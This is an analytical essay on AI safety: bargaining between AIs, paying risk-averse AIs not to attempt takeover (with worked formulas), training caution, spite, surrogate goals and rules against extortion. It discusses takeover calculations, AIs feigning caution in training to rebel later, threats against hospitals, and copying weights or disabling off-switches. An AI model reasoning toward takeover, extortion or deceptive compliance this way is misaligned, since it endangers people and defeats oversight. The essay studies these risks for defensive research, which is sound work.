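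Waiting to see the other side's commitment would avoid this war, but an agent known to wait encourages the other side to demand more. In one response DiGiovanni describes, Alice blocks information about Bob's commitments until it can make a better commitment of its own. Bob then gains nothing by committing early to influence Alice. But Bob might do the same, and each could then make its demand without knowing the other's.

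Adding reputation to the model would not necessarily make the AIs more peaceful. An AI that expected to bargain with many others might want to be known for fairness, or it might fight a damaging war over a small prize so that later opponents would believe its threats. States have the same two incentives, but a government can usually back down from a threat with some loss of reputation, an option that a binding commitment would remove.

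The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes ways to make such conflicts less harmful that don't require the two sides to agree on what is fair. The two sides could commit in advance to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Or an AI could give its successor a surrogate goal, an extra aim that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that an opponent would threaten the extra aim instead. Carrying out that threat would do less damage to what the first AI wanted. These arrangements need preparation, and an AI that rushed into a crude commitment might no longer be able to adopt them.

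## Narrow dispositions that might hold without social enforcement

An AI that answers to no colleagues, fears no retaliation and needs no reputation will hold back only if it prefers to. That preference could be much narrower than goodwill towards people. Researchers have suggested making AIs dislike risk, ensuring they don't want to hurt others, and getting them to redirect threats towards something harmless. Each would have to work even in an AI whose other aims had turned out badly.

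### A safe salary against a risky victory

Most people would not bet everything they own on a coin toss for a fortune, because their first few thousand dollars matter far more to them than their last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to value resources in a similar way. Even if an AI trained this way had a useless or harmful aim, such as making paperclips, it would prefer a fairly safe salary to a gamble on controlling everything, so people could pay it not to rebel.

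A utility function is a formula for how much an agent values each outcome. If w is the AI's wealth in dollars, the proposal's main example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This gives 0 for no money, about 0.63 for $100 and about 0.993 for $500. It never reaches 1, so the whole universe is worth only slightly more to this AI than $500.

Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is then worth about 0.5. Suppose it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperating is worth more if

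0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true once x reaches about $394. A risk-neutral AI, which values every extra dollar equally, would want more than half the universe even if it were certain of being paid.

The same reasoning works for any chance of success p and any chance of payment q. The AI cooperates if q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than p, so the payment has to exceed

−100 × ln(1 − p/q).

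| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Smallest sufficient payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 89% | 90% | $450 |
| 95% | 90% | None |

If a rebellion would succeed with probability p and people would pay the AI with probability q, even an unlimited payment is worth at most q to the AI, while rebelling is worth p. No payment is enough when p is at least as high as q. Risk aversion therefore won't restrain an AI that is sure it can take a decisive opportunity, and neither will deterrence. Forethought accepts this limit and proposes paying earlier AIs, whose rebellions would still have some chance of failing, to do safety research or reveal their real aims.

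Within that limit, the payments could be very small. If the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley calculates that an AI with a salary worth $800 today would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. This assumes that the AI is certain of its salary. If it sees a 1% chance that people will stop paying, the threshold drops to just under 99%, and no pay rise can raise it above 99%. Making the promise of payment more believable would therefore help more than increasing the amount.

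### How much caution, and whose money

An AI can also be too risk-averse. In the extreme case, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Too little risk aversion is less of a problem, so developers would not have to set the level precisely. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a superhuman AI.

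The formula describes constant absolute risk aversion, which means the AI accepts and refuses the same gambles whether it is rich or poor. Most people become more willing to risk a given sum as they get richer, but an AI that followed the formula would not, even if it saved up its wages.

If each copy of a model values a payment to any other copy as much as a payment to itself, 10 cents a day in total is enough for all of them. If each copy cares only about its own money, people must pay every copy. Forethought recommends paying every copy in either case, because the sums are small.

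Copies might also reason that a gamble too risky for one copy is worth taking together, as an insurance company can accept risks that a household can't. Forethought answers that under this formula, an agent that dislikes each of several independent gambles also dislikes the whole set. But promises of payment to many copies aren't independent, since people who cheat one copy will probably cheat them all. Suppose ten copies share their wealth, and each has a separate 10% chance of taking over. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the copies think people are 51% likely to keep their word, a single copy would cooperate but the ten together would rebel. The example assumes that one copy's failure would not stop the others, so catching the first attempt quickly would help preserve the deal.

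### Teaching a model to dislike risk

Developers could write risk aversion into a model's constitution, or train the model on documents that describe AIs as risk-averse. Forethought also suggests training it with real money, by offering choices such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and letting it spend its winnings within limits. Points in a game would be cheaper, but an AI that wants paperclips might learn to be careful with points and still gamble for paperclips. If it knows how many paperclips a dollar buys and acts sensibly on that knowledge, it can be careful with dollars only if it is also careful with paperclips. Forethought therefore conjectures that training with real resources would shape whatever aims the AI has.

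Nobody can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world in training, so caution learned with small sums has to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hypothetical gambles. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option at astronomical stakes 2% of the time. Training at low stakes raised this to about 70% with the best methods. That is a large effect, but an AI that chose safely 70% of the time would choose safely on all of five independent opportunities only about 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say that the risk aversion isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

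In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a description of its own character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They then trained another copy, which could not see the description, to respond as the teacher would.

All four models the researchers tested were cautious when they could read the description. After training without the description, Google's two Gemma models had acquired nearly all of this caution, and the two Qwen models much less. When the researchers changed the question format, however, the best Qwen versions did better than models trained directly on worked answers. In all four models, statements about what kind of agent the model is worked better than procedures for particular situations.

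The training had the unwanted effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which could weaken the whole proposal. A salary restrains an AI only if the AI cares about future payments, so training that makes it cautious but impatient could make deals harder.

Ordinary safety training may already push models in the right direction. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. They regard this partly as a drawback, because an overly cautious adviser may miss good economic opportunities.

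### Why not instil good aims instead?

Forethought argues that it should be easier to make an AI risk-averse than to give it good aims. This is a reply to the objection that anyone who can reliably do the first could perhaps use the same skill to do the second, and then nobody would need to pay the AI. A trainer can use a formula to check a choice between two gambles, but can't easily check whether an AI has followed instructions across millions of lines of code. Risk aversion is also compatible with many different aims, so training that fails to produce good aims might still produce caution. Models can also learn it quickly. In one experiment, 32 examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously, so an AI might become risk-averse before it understands its situation well enough to fake it.

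This reply explains well why the training signal would be cleaner. The argument from speed is weaker, because a trait a model learns quickly may also be easy to remove. In the trading-ship experiment, 164 altered examples undid most of a trained restraint. Forethought also concedes that an AI that already had ambitious aims and knew it was in training could pretend to be cautious and rebel later.

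Some critics in the LessWrong discussion object to the proposal even if the training works. They argue that a risk-averse AI might wait until it was almost certain to win, whereas a risk-neutral one might attempt a takeover while still weak, fail, and give the world unmistakable evidence of danger. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the same worry about losing "warning shots". MacAskill answered that an AI paid to show evidence of its bad aims would have a similar effect without the damage.

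Thornley adds that an AI would not attempt a takeover without some real chance of success, so hoping for early attempts is dangerous. People could instead give a risk-averse AI some money, tell it to donate it all to a particular charity and promise that nothing will happen to it if it disobeys. An AI with other aims should spend the money on those. One critic doubts that this would alarm governments as much as a failed takeover, and also suspects that a very cautious AI might never accept a deal. Both doubts seem reasonable. An AI that suspected a test could also make the donation anyway.

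Risk aversion can also be dangerous when an AI applies it to the fate of the world instead of its own money. Forethought gives the example of a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare and might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something even worse. Forethought therefore advises companies to pair this kind of risk aversion with following instructions within firm limits, not with a single aim of maximising welfare.

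### Keeping spite out

An AI that has already won no longer faces a risky choice, so risk aversion would do little to protect the people it had defeated. A lack of spite might still protect them from deliberate cruelty, but it would not stop the AI from taking resources they needed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The definition covers a general wish to harm, a desire for revenge, and hatred of a particular group.

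Spite also makes war more likely between sides that could still reach a deal. In the earlier bargaining example, where each side could expect 40% of the pot from fighting, any split between 40–60 and 60–40 was better for both than war. If each side minds the other's gains half as much as it values its own, only splits between about 47–53 and 53–47 are still better than war. If each minds the other's gains just as much as it values its own, both would accept only an equal split, and neither would prefer it to war.

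The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preferences because they may last longer than other traits. An agent generally tries to protect its preferences, because with different ones it would pursue different things, but it has no such reason to protect a habit that is no longer useful. An AI can protect its preferences only once it understands its own training well enough to resist changes. Until then, further training can overwrite them, as it has overwritten other trained traits.

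The argument is also less reassuring about spite than it seems. A lack of spite is the absence of a preference, so an AI might not defend it the way it would defend an aim. It could have a reason to become spiteful, because opponents are more likely to believe a threat from an agent that enjoys carrying threats out. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this advantage as one way training could produce spite. If AIs train against one another, those that seem willing to fight at a loss may win more concessions, and training would then strengthen whatever made them willing.

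Competitive scoring could have the same effect more directly. Suppose two AIs would each score 10, but one can give up 1 point to take 3 from the other, leaving the scores at 9 and 7. If developers keep whichever AI scores higher, they reward the one that did harm, even though it lowered its own score. Judging each AI by its own score would instead reward it for leaving the other alone.

An AI can also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. In experiments, people take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again, and they tend to base the punishment on the offence rather than on what would deter the next one. Training may also fail to correct an AI's disposition to punish if the AI never acts on it. If several AIs cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever, none of them betrays another, so no training example shows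 that the punishment is far too harsh.

To address these causes, developers could judge AIs by absolute scores, replace some zero-sum contests, filter out human examples of pointless revenge and search for situations that provoke cruelty. The Center on Long-Term Risk isn't confident that such steps would work on an AI whose other aims had gone wrong. They would have to influence the rough tendencies that form early in training, and those tendencies would have to persist predictably when the AI settled on its final aims. The precautions still seem worth taking, because most of them need little effort and don't require solving the larger problem of alignment.

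These dispositions also carry a small risk that opponents will offer worse deals to an AI they know bears no grudges. This would mainly hurt AIs that share human aims. The center expects the effect to be minor because opponents often won't know how spiteful an AI is.

### Giving threats a harmless target

An AI without spite may still make threats, because threats can get it what it wants. A surrogate goal keeps threats just as useful to the AI making them, but reduces the damage when a threat fails. It is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* how such changes might prevent disastrous conflicts between AIs.

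Suppose a hostile AI threatens to wipe the archive of another AI, the target, unless the target hands over computing time worth 30. The target would lose 100 if its archive were wiped, and the hostile AI would lose 10 by wiping it. The target gives in 80% of the time. On average, the target loses 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44, and the hostile AI gains 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22.

Now suppose the target first hands its affairs to a successor with one additional aim, to keep a certain file of random numbers from being deleted. The successor gives in to threats against this file exactly as often as to threats against the archive. The hostile AI loses only 9 by deleting the file, so it threatens the file instead of the archive. Its average gain rises slightly, to 22.2, while the target's average loss falls from 44 to 24, because the file was worthless to the target before it acquired the new aim.

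The result depends on how often the successor gives in. If it gave in to threats against the file only 70% of the time, the hostile AI would gain only 18.3 from them and would go back to threatening the archive. If it gave in 90% of the time, the target would lose 27 on average, which is more than 24 but much less than 44. The hostile AI also has to believe that the new aim is real. A spiteful AI might refuse the substitute because it would want the target to suffer a real loss. Keeping spite out of AIs would therefore also make surrogate goals more useful.

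Safe Pareto improvements can also help when demands clash. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over which values to give a successor. One demands 50% of the influence. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each could add a clause that commits it, if the talks fail, to try to take over without using doomsday devices. The clause applies only if the other AI has one too. Their demands stay the same and they may still fight, but the fight is less destructive. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though with important differences.

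Making conflict less harmful can encourage the conduct that leads to it. An AI that expects failed talks to do little harm may demand more, much as a driver with good insurance may take less care. Its opponent will probably accept an arrangement to limit the harm only if the arrangement doesn't change the AI's demands. The two sides might also prefer different ways of limiting the harm and be unable to agree on one.

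Developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, which is otherwise a sensible rule. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal when it most needed one.

DiGiovanni's agenda concerns AIs that bargain with one another. Applying it to threats against people is a difficult inference, because people can't choose to dread losing a worthless file. They could let an AI with a surrogate goal negotiate for them, but they would have to trust that AI.

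### Whether "no extortion" can be as clear as "no gas"

A plain rule against extortion would be closer to a weapons taboo than a surrogate goal, which still lets an AI make threats. "No gas" works as a line partly because, as Schelling argued, each enemy can expect the other to recognise it. Investigators can also test the soil for evidence that a shell contained gas. Extortion is harder to identify because it depends on what a message means and why somebody sent it.

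In DiGiovanni's description of threats, the threatener says it will cause some harm if the target does not give in, even though causing it would leave the threatener worse off. It would normally have no reason to cause the harm except to support a demand. This suggests a test for telling apart messages that could use almost the same words. By this test, an AI that says it will cut off a hospital's power unless it gets more computing time is committing extortion. If it says it will stop maintaining the hospital's software unless someone pays, it may only be refusing to work for free, although this depends on what it had already promised. If it says the power will fail unless someone replaces a transformer, it is giving a useful warning, provided the claim is true.

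Deterrence is a harder case for a rule against extortion, because "if you attack me, I will retaliate" also threatens harm that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AIs to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and it considers distinguishing this from spite an unsolved problem. The rule could make an exception for self-defence, but the two sides could then dispute who attacked first. Iraq claimed a right to defend its territory while it was using gas. With such an exception, the rule would resemble a partial limit ("some gas") more than a complete ban ("no gas").

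Developers could drop the exception and forbid an AI from ever making harm to someone conditional on what that person does. This rule would be clearer, but the AI could no longer deter anyone. People would welcome that if the AI turned out to be hostile, but developers have to choose the rule before they know whether it will, and a well-meaning AI that could never threaten to retaliate would be easy to exploit.

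A rule inside an AI has one advantage over a limit between enemies, in that only the AI has to recognise when it applies. A capable AI may know that it is making a threat even if the wording would fool an outsider. But its trainers must label examples of extortion correctly, and they would probably disagree about the hard cases. A formula can settle a choice between two gambles, but not these cases. A vague rule would also let the AI make excuses like "just a small weapon".

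It would be easier to check whether an AI follows rules against specific acts, such as copying its weights to an outside computer, disabling an off-switch or making a pathogen. Investigators could look for traces of these acts in computer logs or laboratories, although a skilled AI might hide them. Such rules are as simple as "no gas", but they would leave the AI free to threaten people by other means.

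A rule could also forbid an AI from carrying out threats, rather than from making them, so that it would never spend resources on harming someone for refusing a demand. Cutting off a hospital's power, for example, leaves evidence, as a gas attack does. A threat also loses most of its effect once the target knows that the AI will not act on it. The AI could still bluff people who did not know about the rule, or cut off the power and claim another reason for doing so.
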